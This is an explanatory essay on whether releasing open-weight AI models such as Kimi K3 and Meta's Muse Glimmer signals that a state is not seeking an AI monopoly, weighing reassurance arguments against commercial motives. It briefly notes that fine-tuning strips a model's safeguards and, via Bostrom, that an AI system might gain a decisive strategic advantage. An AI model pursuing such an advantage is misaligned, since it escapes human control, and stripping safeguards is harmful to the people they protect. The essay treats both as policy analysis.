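# Open-weight model release as a signal that a state is not monopolizing AI capability

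## What open-weight release is and what a rival state fears

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Companies in China, the United States and France have released strong models this way since 2023, and rival governments can download them too. A government that lets its companies release their best models may therefore be showing other states that it does not mean to keep a decisive AI capability to itself, even if the companies also have commercial reasons for the release.

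On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The company promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July. It released them late that night with a technical report and some of its training software, according to *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技. Public bodies in China readily promoted the model. Beijing Municipal Government announced the launch in English within two days, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). After the weights came out, Mo and Wu (2026) linked the release to "openness, cooperation and knowledge sharing" in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*, written for the Chinese news service ECNS.

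An official in Washington can be certain that the US government can now hold and run the model, but can infer less about Beijing's intentions. A state bent on AI supremacy could still have let a company in its capital release K3, because the Americans already had better models. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that K3 trailed two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also had commercial reasons to publish the model, unrelated to reassuring anyone.

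### What a download contains

A large language model is a collection of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm turns during training until the model can predict text and eventually write it. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, but anyone who has the finished weights can skip it and needs only enough hardware to run the model. K3 still requires a lot of hardware. At one byte per number, its weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which any large state could afford but few hobbyists could.

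Most people use the strongest American models as a service instead of downloading them. An app sends what they type to the company's computers and returns an answer. The company can record what they ask, refuse to answer, change the model overnight or cut them off. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

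A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up this control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. The French developer Mistral warns that the protections on its own servers do not come with the downloaded model. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcement is weak. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

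A suspicious government can test a model more thoroughly and privately if it can download the weights than if it has to use the developer's service. The British and American government bodies that test AI models examined K3 after its launch and published their first results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model, they ran only a selection of their usual cyber tests and had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. An agency with the weights on its own machines can run whatever tests it likes for as long as it likes, without anyone in Beijing seeing the questions.

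Politicians and companies often call these releases "open source", which overstates how open they are. In software and in science, the term means that outsiders can see the code, data and methods, and so can rebuild or improve the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla does mention a public consortium in Switzerland that released weights, data and training code together. Moonshot went further than many companies with K3 by also releasing the technical report and three pieces of the software behind the training, but 凤凰网科技's list of what it released does not include training data.

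A rival state's engineers can find out what an open-weight model does, but without the training data and full training code they cannot reproduce it from scratch. The developer has therefore shared a product but only part of the ability to make the next one. The engineers also cannot fully check where the model came from. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American, "We might not know what's in there." An intelligence service would presumably have the same worry.

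### The advantage that states fear

A rival state fears that the leading state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as "the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power", together with the ability to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest have in mind AI systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. A state that alone had such systems might design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks or run unusually skillful influence campaigns, and some writers think it might even escape nuclear deterrence. A small lead might also grow if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The most extreme fear is what Patell and Guest call trampling, in which the leading state uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival.

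Their paper treats the United States as the likely leader and asks how it could reassure others. The same reasoning applies if China leads and officials in Washington are worried. On present rankings, officials in Beijing have more reason to worry about American models. In Mozilla's copy of one widely used index from 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were all closed and the next four all had open weights.

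Whether anyone could gain such an advantage is disputed, and Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear". A state with nuclear weapons can still strike back at a rival with more capable AI. The state leading in AI would therefore have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require a series of hard technical conditions to hold at once. Patell and Guest take their definition from the researcher Coates, who concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough to gain such an advantage.

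The fear can do harm even if it is mistaken. A government that believes its survival is at stake may prefer to attack early, while it still can, even at the risk of nuclear war. Specialists disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They also mention that a frightened government might let its own developers cut corners on safety to keep up. This danger seems easier to imagine because nobody has to decide to start a war.

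A rival state's fear rests on three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the other state is on its way to one, and that it would use that advantage to trample others. The rival may be unsure of any of them. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes reassurance easier than it looks, because the rival needs only enough confidence to refrain from acting, not proof. It may also expect to catch up in time, in which case the reassurance has to last only until then. Published weights don't affect the first belief. They could weaken the second, since a state can hardly gain a decisive advantage from a model its rivals are also running. They bear less directly on the third, through what the decision to publish may reveal about the people who allowed it.

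### Talk, cost and confidence

In international relations, reassurance means persuading a rival that one does not intend to threaten it. States routinely do this by giving notice of military exercises or keeping a telephone line open between capitals. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust between states and the risk of war by misunderstanding. An open-weight release differs from most of these measures because one side can do it without the other's agreement or participation.

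A rival still has to decide whether to believe what it sees, and that depends partly on how costly the act would be to fake. When a used-car seller says the engine is sound, the buyer learns almost nothing, because sellers with failing engines say the same. This is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and so proves little. If the seller offers to pay for all repairs for two years, the buyer learns much more, because a seller with a bad engine would lose money on the promise. The warranty is a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone with the feared intention would find it too expensive to imitate.

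At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", as Scientific American reports. The statement alone is cheap talk, since a leader who planned to hoard AI could say the same. Publishing K3 was an irreversible act, but that alone does not make it a credible signal of restraint. Moonshot surely spent heavily to train the model, but the amount does not determine whether the release is a costly signal. It is one only if a state seeking a monopoly would have had more to lose by permitting the release than a restrained state would, and settling that takes a more formal argument.

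### The main releases

Meta popularized open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and DeepSeek's R1 drew the world's attention to Chinese ones two years later. The list has since grown quickly, through the end of 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the successor to K3 on 5 November. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) covered Ergo, which Amazon unveiled at its annual conference in Las Vegas on 1 December. The list also includes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, based on a news aggregator, AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, based on an August 2026 report in the Hindustan Times.

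| Date of release | Developer | Model | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta (US) | Llama | Made open-weight language models popular |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek (China) | R1 | Came close to the leading closed models of its day |
| April 2025 | Meta (US) | Llama 4 | Fell short of expectations |
| August 2025 | OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | OpenAI's strongest models remain a service |
| By June 2026 | Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | Then the strongest open-weight model on government cyber tests |
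| 15 July 2026 | Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling | The company's first model |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer | Followed the closed Muse Spark |
| By September 2026 | DeepSeek (China) | V4 series | Includes V4.1 Flash |
| By autumn 2026 | Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-27B | Over 13,000 "likes" on Hugging Face in its first month |
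| About 1 November 2026 | Mistral (France) | Large 4 | One trillion parameters |
| Early November 2026 | Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Further training on top of K3 |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon (US) | Ergo | 1.1 trillion parameters |

Chinese companies dominate the market for open-weight models, as Khaleej Times notes, though several American entries appeared in the second half of 2026. Some of these developers have changed their release policies more than once, mostly for commercial reasons.

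### Two claims that a release might support

A state that points to this list as proof of good faith could be claiming either that it shares what it has or that it holds nothing decisive back. The two claims sound alike, but a rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage needs to hear the second.

A rival can check the first claim, at least in part, by downloading the model and comparing it with the one the company sells. K3 does well on this check because Moonshot described it as its most capable model and then published it. Other developers share more selectively. Alibaba publishes models such as Qwen3.8-27B but offers Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, only through its own servers, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup by a small technical site. Mistral has given some corporate partners early access to a specialised variant of Large 4.

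The second claim concerns everything that nobody has published, and downloads provide no evidence about that. Even a developer that shares its best model has it before anyone else does. According to Moonshot's launch post, an early version of K3 was doing most of the team's work on kernel optimisation (tuning the low-level code that runs on the chips) before the public had heard of the model. The delay may have been short for K3, but a rival can't tell how long it was from the download.

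When Moonshot announced its next model, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the company's scores on an internal hacking benchmark, which were 81.0% for K3.1 Pro and 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Shortly before the announcement, the Chinese government had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware.

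A careful developer and a careful state would take these precautions, but so would a state that wanted to keep the best offensive tools at home, and Washington cannot easily tell the two apart. Moonshot offers the weights of a filtered model for download, and the capability it filtered out is the one a defence ministry worries about most.

Better testing of a released model also cannot establish whether a state has a stronger one. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, UK AISI / CAISI found that Moonshot's K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The result is a useful measure of K3, but it doesn't show whether a stronger system is running elsewhere in China.

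## The case that open release reassures rivals

A supporter of open release can argue that it gives Washington reason to worry less, even though tests of K3 reveal nothing about stronger systems elsewhere in China. Once Beijing allows a strong model to be released, no later leader can take it back. American engineers can examine it on their own machines without relying on the publisher's claims. They can also use it, which shrinks the lead that China would need in order to dominate. And if Beijing keeps allowing such releases as the models improve, the Americans have some basis for expecting more of them. The same argument applies to American releases and Chinese fears.

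Few supporters make the whole argument. Politicians, executives and researchers have made parts of it, but most were worried about other problems, such as the power of large companies or the exclusion of poorer countries.

### Who argues for openness, and why

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the Shanghai conference on 17 July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Taken at face value, that rules out a Chinese monopoly as well as an American one. But most of his specific offers were for developing countries: 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, AI centres run jointly with regional blocs such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system.

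Xi also celebrated the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which he described as an answer to the call of the Global South. It had launched the day before with 29 member countries, according to Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*. Reuters read the speech as a pitch for a coalition to rival Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Officials in Washington could easily see both the speech and the organization as a bid for allies.

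The computer scientist Andrew Ng notes in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that countries across Africa have adopted DeepSeek and other Chinese models far more widely than American ones. He calls open release a "brilliant move" by the Chinese companies. His argument concerns access and influence. An African ministry that runs DeepSeek gains a cheap tool, but its use of the model does not make the United States more secure.

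Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known American case for open release in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wanted to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. He also argued that closing American models to keep them from China would fail, because spies could steal them anyway, and would leave the United States and its allies worse off. He hoped that American companies would work closely with their government to secure a lasting advantage. Zuckerberg was telling Americans that they could release models openly and keep their lead, which is nearly the opposite of telling the Chinese that they need not fear that lead.

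Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, worries mainly about companies. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that open models handle about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about four percent of the money. He accuses the big closed developers of locking customers into the software around their models, much as tractor makers sold farmers the machine but kept control of its code. Mozilla also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories, including Meta and OpenAI. The signatories warn against leaving critical technology to a few providers and promise that open models will "extend American technological leadership". The letter would offer little reassurance to a Chinese official looking for signs of American restraint.

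Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper come closest to an argument about states. In June 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing and agreed to further talks on AI, they wrote in The Wire China that open-weight models would be a good subject for those talks. Researchers in either country can check a published model against a common standard, with "no blind trust" required. They suggest starting with a technical working group instead of a treaty. However, they mostly want the two governments to guard against misuse of published models, which threatens both countries. Neither government would learn from the working group whether the other was keeping a better model to itself.

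### A copy that keeps working

A US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Stanford computer scientist James Landay sees this as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as leverage in trade disputes. A state that relied on a closed model could lose access if the supplier country's government changed its policy. If the state holds the weights, its copy keeps working through sanctions, a change of government or a war.

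The letter that Microsoft published lists this permanence among the risks of open weights, but it is also what makes them attractive to a rival. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift problem" with promises of restraint. A government may make a promise sincerely and break it later, because new people take office or because overwhelming power changes the people already there. Publishing a model's weights avoids this problem for that model, because the publisher cannot withdraw them if its intentions change.

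Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very hard for a state to trample its rivals even if it wanted to. An open release is at best a very small guarantee of this kind, because the state gives up sole possession of one model but can still keep the next one to itself. Models also become outdated quickly. Moonshot had a successor to K3 available for download in a little over three months. A rival that relied on published weights for its safety would therefore need a steady supply of new ones.

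### What inspection can settle

A government can test a downloaded model in private and also study its inner workings. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* presents this kind of study as an advantage over closed models, whose inner workings only the company's own staff can examine. Loke and Casper point out in The Wire China that official testing is already under way in the United States and China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, which did not require Beijing's permission, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models in China.

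How much a rival gains from this depends on what it wants to know. Patell and Guest argue that to be confident another state could not use AI to trample it, a rival would have to believe both that the highly capable systems it knows about lack the dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them, and that no other highly capable systems exist.

Released weights help rivals assess the systems they know about a good deal, though less than one might expect. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so an analyst who sees the public version refuse to plan a cyberattack can't tell whether a copy used by the publisher's army would also refuse. Tests of raw ability are more informative, but they may underestimate what the publisher can do with the model. Krikorian argues that power is moving to the "harness", the layer of software around a model that determines what it can access, remember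 and act on. If he is right, two states with identical weights could get quite different results, and the tester would have to guess how good the publisher's harness is.

The missing training data and code limit inspection too. In Stanford HAI's article, Landay calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" and would also require the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an account of the data that outsiders can audit. A rival with all of that could estimate much better what the publisher can build next. It could also build the same thing itself, which is presumably one reason publishers withhold so much.

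A rival cannot rule out unknown systems by inspecting weights alone. Patell and Guest suggest that it might need to track large amounts of computing power inside the other country, so that nobody could train a powerful model in a secret data centre. They call such measures "relatively invasive". Inspecting weights is much better suited to Loke and Casper's purpose of shared safety standards for public models than to reassuring a government that fears a monopoly.

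### Narrowing the gap

A state can dominate through AI only if it is well ahead, so a release that lets others catch up should make domination harder. The effect depends on who publishes. Suppose the leading state's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and its rival's best scores 70. If the leader publishes a model that scores 90, the rival can use it, and the gap falls from 30 points to 10. If the rival publishes its own 70-point model, the leader gains almost nothing and the gap stays at 30.

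K3 came from China, the trailing state, so access to its weights hardly changed Washington's position, apart from whatever American engineers could learn about building models cheaply. Beijing would gain a great deal if Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5. The diffusion argument is therefore strongest when the leading state publishes, but that state also has the most to give up.

Published weights are widely downloaded and reused. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, and that Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 200,000 derivative models. These figures measure popularity, and a small model that runs on a laptop counts as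 much as K3.

Officials' warnings about open releases are better evidence that they give rivals something of strategic value. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA, a US government agency, warned that "countries of concern" could build on American open models for military and intelligence work, including target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. Officials usually give such warnings as reasons against release, but if they are right, a rival that has the weights is not as far behind as it would be without them.

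### Bostrom on monopoly and the race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined the effects of openness in 2017, when most leading developers still published much of their research. By openness he meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. His reasoning applies only partly to today's open-weight releases, which leave out much of the method but give recipients a finished model without the cost of training it.

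Bostrom expects openness to make a monopoly less likely. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work close to the state of the art. He thinks a single company or small group is more likely to find a crucial algorithm and keep it secret than to corner most of the world's computing power, and openness would prevent that secrecy.

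He illustrates the advantage of a large closed project with a model he admits is unrealistically simple. In the model, building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* ideas with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people who share everything they find, but only with each other, the corresponding probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q*^*k*. The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher, and this ratio rises steeply with the number of ideas.

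Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.02 and that a loner and a team of ten each have ten years to work. The loner's chance of finding a given idea, *p*, is then about 0.18, and the team's, *q*, is about 0.86. If the project needs three ideas, the team is about 109 times as likely as the loner to find them all. If everyone publishes and the prize goes to whoever adds the last idea, Bostrom expects a group's chance of winning to grow only roughly in proportion to its size, so the team would be about ten times as likely to win as the loner.

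A government that fears a huge, secretive national project in a rival state should welcome this result. But Bostrom points out that if the last missing piece of advanced AI is an idea, and plenty of hardware is already available, openness gives small groups a better chance of finding that idea, and one of them might then gain control of the future.

Openness also brings competitors closer together, which he thinks could be dangerous. A developer with a working system might need six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. It could afford to wait if it led by a year, but if it led by only a month, a less careful developer would probably overtake it. The more competitors are near the front, the more likely at least one of them is to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Safety measures that slow a system down raise the same problem. A developer far ahead could tolerate for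 a while a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but a developer in a close race would lose by using it.

Bostrom also worries about a world in which many independent powers have advanced AI and cannot coordinate. He argues that if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, each additional power raises the chance that somebody uses it. He thinks a closer race is bad on balance for humanity's long-term survival, although he finds the lower risk of monopoly attractive. A state that fears for its own survival might well weigh these effects differently.

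A successful policy of openness would therefore give each of two rival states less reason to fear that the other was pulling away, but more reason to rush. They might still feel insecure, because one of them could win even a close race. Bostrom mentions that after a period of balance, one AI system or a coalition of them could make a breakthrough that brings a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom describes how openness could calm an AI race. If competitors expect to share fully in the benefits of advanced AI even when they lose, they have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. They would have to believe beforehand that the benefits will be shared, and Bostrom thinks openness about goals and governance might foster this trust. He considers openness about capabilities and plans more useful than openness about code for helping outsiders see what is coming.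 A state can let its companies publish weights while keeping quiet about its plans.

### What a record of releases is worth

A long series of releases is harder to dismiss as a stunt than a single one. Chinese companies "have gained trust by publicizing their weights and architectures", according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot kept its promise to publish K3, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* counts the upload as a day early.

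The Jamestown Foundation reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as K3. Observers who expected Beijing to forbid the release have to change some belief, perhaps about whether Beijing wants a monopoly, or perhaps only about how important Beijing thinks K3 is.

Patell and Guest accept that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more credible. Other governments may be inclined to believe a state that has behaved well, and may also expect it to value its reputation too much to sacrifice it. Both effects could fade if AI made one state overwhelmingly powerful, because how a government behaves while others can punish it is a poor guide to how it will behave once they can't. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

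A government with a good record of open releases can also stop them at any time. Bostrom considered a developer that publishes early, while the stakes are low, and stops when the critical time comes. He concluded that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Nobody can undo the release of K3, but Beijing can block the next release and has considered doing so. Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The options went as far as barring public release. The ministry's draft export controls of October 2026 would exempt technology that is already public, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim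 to ensure safety*. But they could cover the weights of future models as large as K3, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports.

Beijing has also not yet had to decide whether to let a company publish a model that is clearly better than American ones, which would be the most telling case. The models it has allowed companies to publish so far were nearly as good as their American rivals, and ChinaTalk describes the country's developers as "fast followers". K3 beat every rival on one leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see), but it was not the strongest model overall.

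## The case that open release reflects self-interest, not restraint

A company that trails the best closed models has good reasons to release the weights of its own, whatever its government intends. It gains users, attention and free help, and it gives up fairly little, because many customers who will pay for the strongest model would have gone elsewhere anyway. If these reasons explain the Chinese releases, Beijing might have allowed them just as readily whether or not it wanted a monopoly, and the releases would not help Washington tell whether it does.

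Publishing also carries little military risk for a country that is behind in AI. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) told the Jamestown Foundation in July 2026 that releasing the weights of China's best models changes little. Most people lack the compute to run them at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the compute, already has stronger models.

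### Users and help from outside

Chinese developers are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of America's compute and was two years behind as a result, according to a text on GitHub that the Jamestown Foundation cites. The foundation also reports that the four largest American technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts together invested less than $40 billion.

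Because of this shortage, a company gives up little by publishing its model's weights. Suppose a start-up has 10,000 chips and needs 8,000 of them to train its next model. If it keeps its current model closed, it has only 2,000 left to serve customers. If it publishes the weights, companies with their own chips can serve everyone else, and the start-up still becomes better known. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Moonshot ran into this capacity limit after launching K3 and had to pause new subscriptions.

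Start-ups can also profit from the attention an open release brings. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot has sought a share of what other companies earn by running its models, and that DeepSeek's fame showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could attract investors and talent. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

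Outside developers improve published models without pay. They adapt them to new languages and uses, find faults, and often share the results, which the original company can build into its next version. The Jamestown Foundation argues that China uses this help to make up for hardware it cannot buy, partly offsetting American export controls on advanced chips.

The returns on open release are slow and uncertain. Chinese developers still rely on steering users of their free models toward paid products, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, doubt that anyone yet knows how lucrative this will be. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate an economic model in which developers decide how open to be and application makers then decide which AI model to adopt. They found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less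 than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later gains. The early loss is an ordinary investment, though an outsider could mistake it for a sacrifice made to reassure other countries. A state seeking a monopoly could let its companies make the same investment.

### A model for Chinese chips

Most AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, so customers who switch to another chip have to rework a lot of code. Published weights make the switch easier. Engineers at a company such as Huawei can see the exact size and structure of a popular model, tune their software to it and measure the results without waiting for the developer to cooperate. Customers can then download the same model and run it on Huawei's chips.

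Liang told his investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the protection that CUDA gives Nvidia, though it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. The Jamestown Foundation considers this a major reason Beijing supports open weights, since Chinese chips need real applications to mature.

DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights privately, but publishing them adds many potential buyers for Huawei's chips, at home and abroad. It also lets Chinese banks, ministries and the armed forces run the models offline and train them further on classified data. The foundation counts this among Beijing's security interests, and it would do little to reassure a rival state.

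Cheap models could strengthen Chinese industry more broadly. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says that open models and China's manufacturing strength reinforce each other because factories, logistics networks and robot makers can adopt AI at low cost. The commission says this advantage might outlast an American lead on benchmarks.

### Undercutting closed rivals

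When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the model. Competition between these hosts pushes prices toward the cost of running the chips, and a closed rival then has to cut its own price or show that its model is worth more. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 far undercut a closed rival. Taboga gives R1's price as $2.19 per million tokens of output (the word fragments by which companies measure use), against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

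K3 fits this motive less well. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used many more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5. Taboga concludes that K3 was nearly as good as the best models and priced accordingly.

Investors seem to have expected K3 to hurt other Chinese developers most. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35 percent and 17 percent, while Nvidia's fell by less than 5 percent. Taboga warns that other news moved markets on those days, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Still, the pattern looks more like a company taking business from domestic rivals than a national campaign against American laboratories.

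### Trust and influence abroad

Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product strategy, has said that the company switched to open release after seeing how R1 had benefited DeepSeek. He said a developer could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its own service: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." He also said that a Chinese company had to release its models openly to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API" (the connection through which a customer's software uses a model on the developer's servers).

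Li was talking about commercial trust. An American company that runs Z.ai's model on its own machines can be sure that its documents stay private and that it will keep its access to the model, without knowing anything about what the Chinese government plans to do with its best systems.

The timing also suggests that companies were responding to the market. Beijing has officially promoted open-source AI since 2017, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, but Z.ai still had a closed flagship seven years later. Baidu's chief executive was among China's strongest defenders of closed models until the company openly released its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. DeepSeek's success came long after the policy began but before the new releases.

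Governments can gain influence from these releases whatever the companies' reasons. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, argues in an article with Xu Lei that countries which adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own. He does not speak for the government, but a foreign official might fear the influence he describes as a benefit.

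Some wealthy countries already depend on Chinese weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in Japan by Rakuten in March 2026 with some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. The article warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. China could do so by withholding the next version, and by then a country may have spent years building software around Chinese models.

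*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about influence. It compares the American and Chinese national AI plans, both of which call for open models. Daniels and Dohmen see these models as a growing source of soft power, the ability to win others over without threats or payment. They recommend that Washington support American open models, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences to counter the influence China hopes to gain. If the United States followed this advice, it would publish more weights to compete harder, and a Chinese official would be right to see little restraint in it.

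### Meta closes and reopens its models

Meta's decisions show how quickly a company's commitment to openness can change. It began publishing the Llama models in February 2023, which gave it influence among developers while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Mark Zuckerberg defended the policy in a July 2024 essay. Fortune (2025) reported that a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of more powerful AI.

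On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and did not publish the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break with Llama, which had received a middling reception. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

The first of these, Muse Glimmer, followed on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as K3, and a licence that permits almost any use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta made it by distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The larger model was Muse Spark, Meta's best, which Meta did not release openly.

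In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg repeated his case against control of AI by a few companies and added that American open models should be the best in the world. Meta also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness would set the company apart and give it a political argument for government support. A critic interviewed by Chan and Ortutay (2026) objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones.

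Meta said in August that the larger release would come within weeks, but it did not release the model, an open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, until 15 October. Meta calls it the strongest open-weight model from an American company. On 12 October, however, Meta had launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it offers only through its own services. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes them as "our most capable models to date", so Meta already had better models to sell when it released the open one.

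Safety may account for some of the delay. Meta gave the open version extra safety training because users can modify it and run it on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). But the licence also protects Meta's revenue. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, though this requirement would presumably not stop a foreign intelligence service from using the model.

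### Alibaba changes course twice

Alibaba released the weights of most of its Qwen models from 2023 onward, but it launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without them. Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about income from the API, according to Chinese press reports from January 2026 cited by the Jamestown Foundation. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer.

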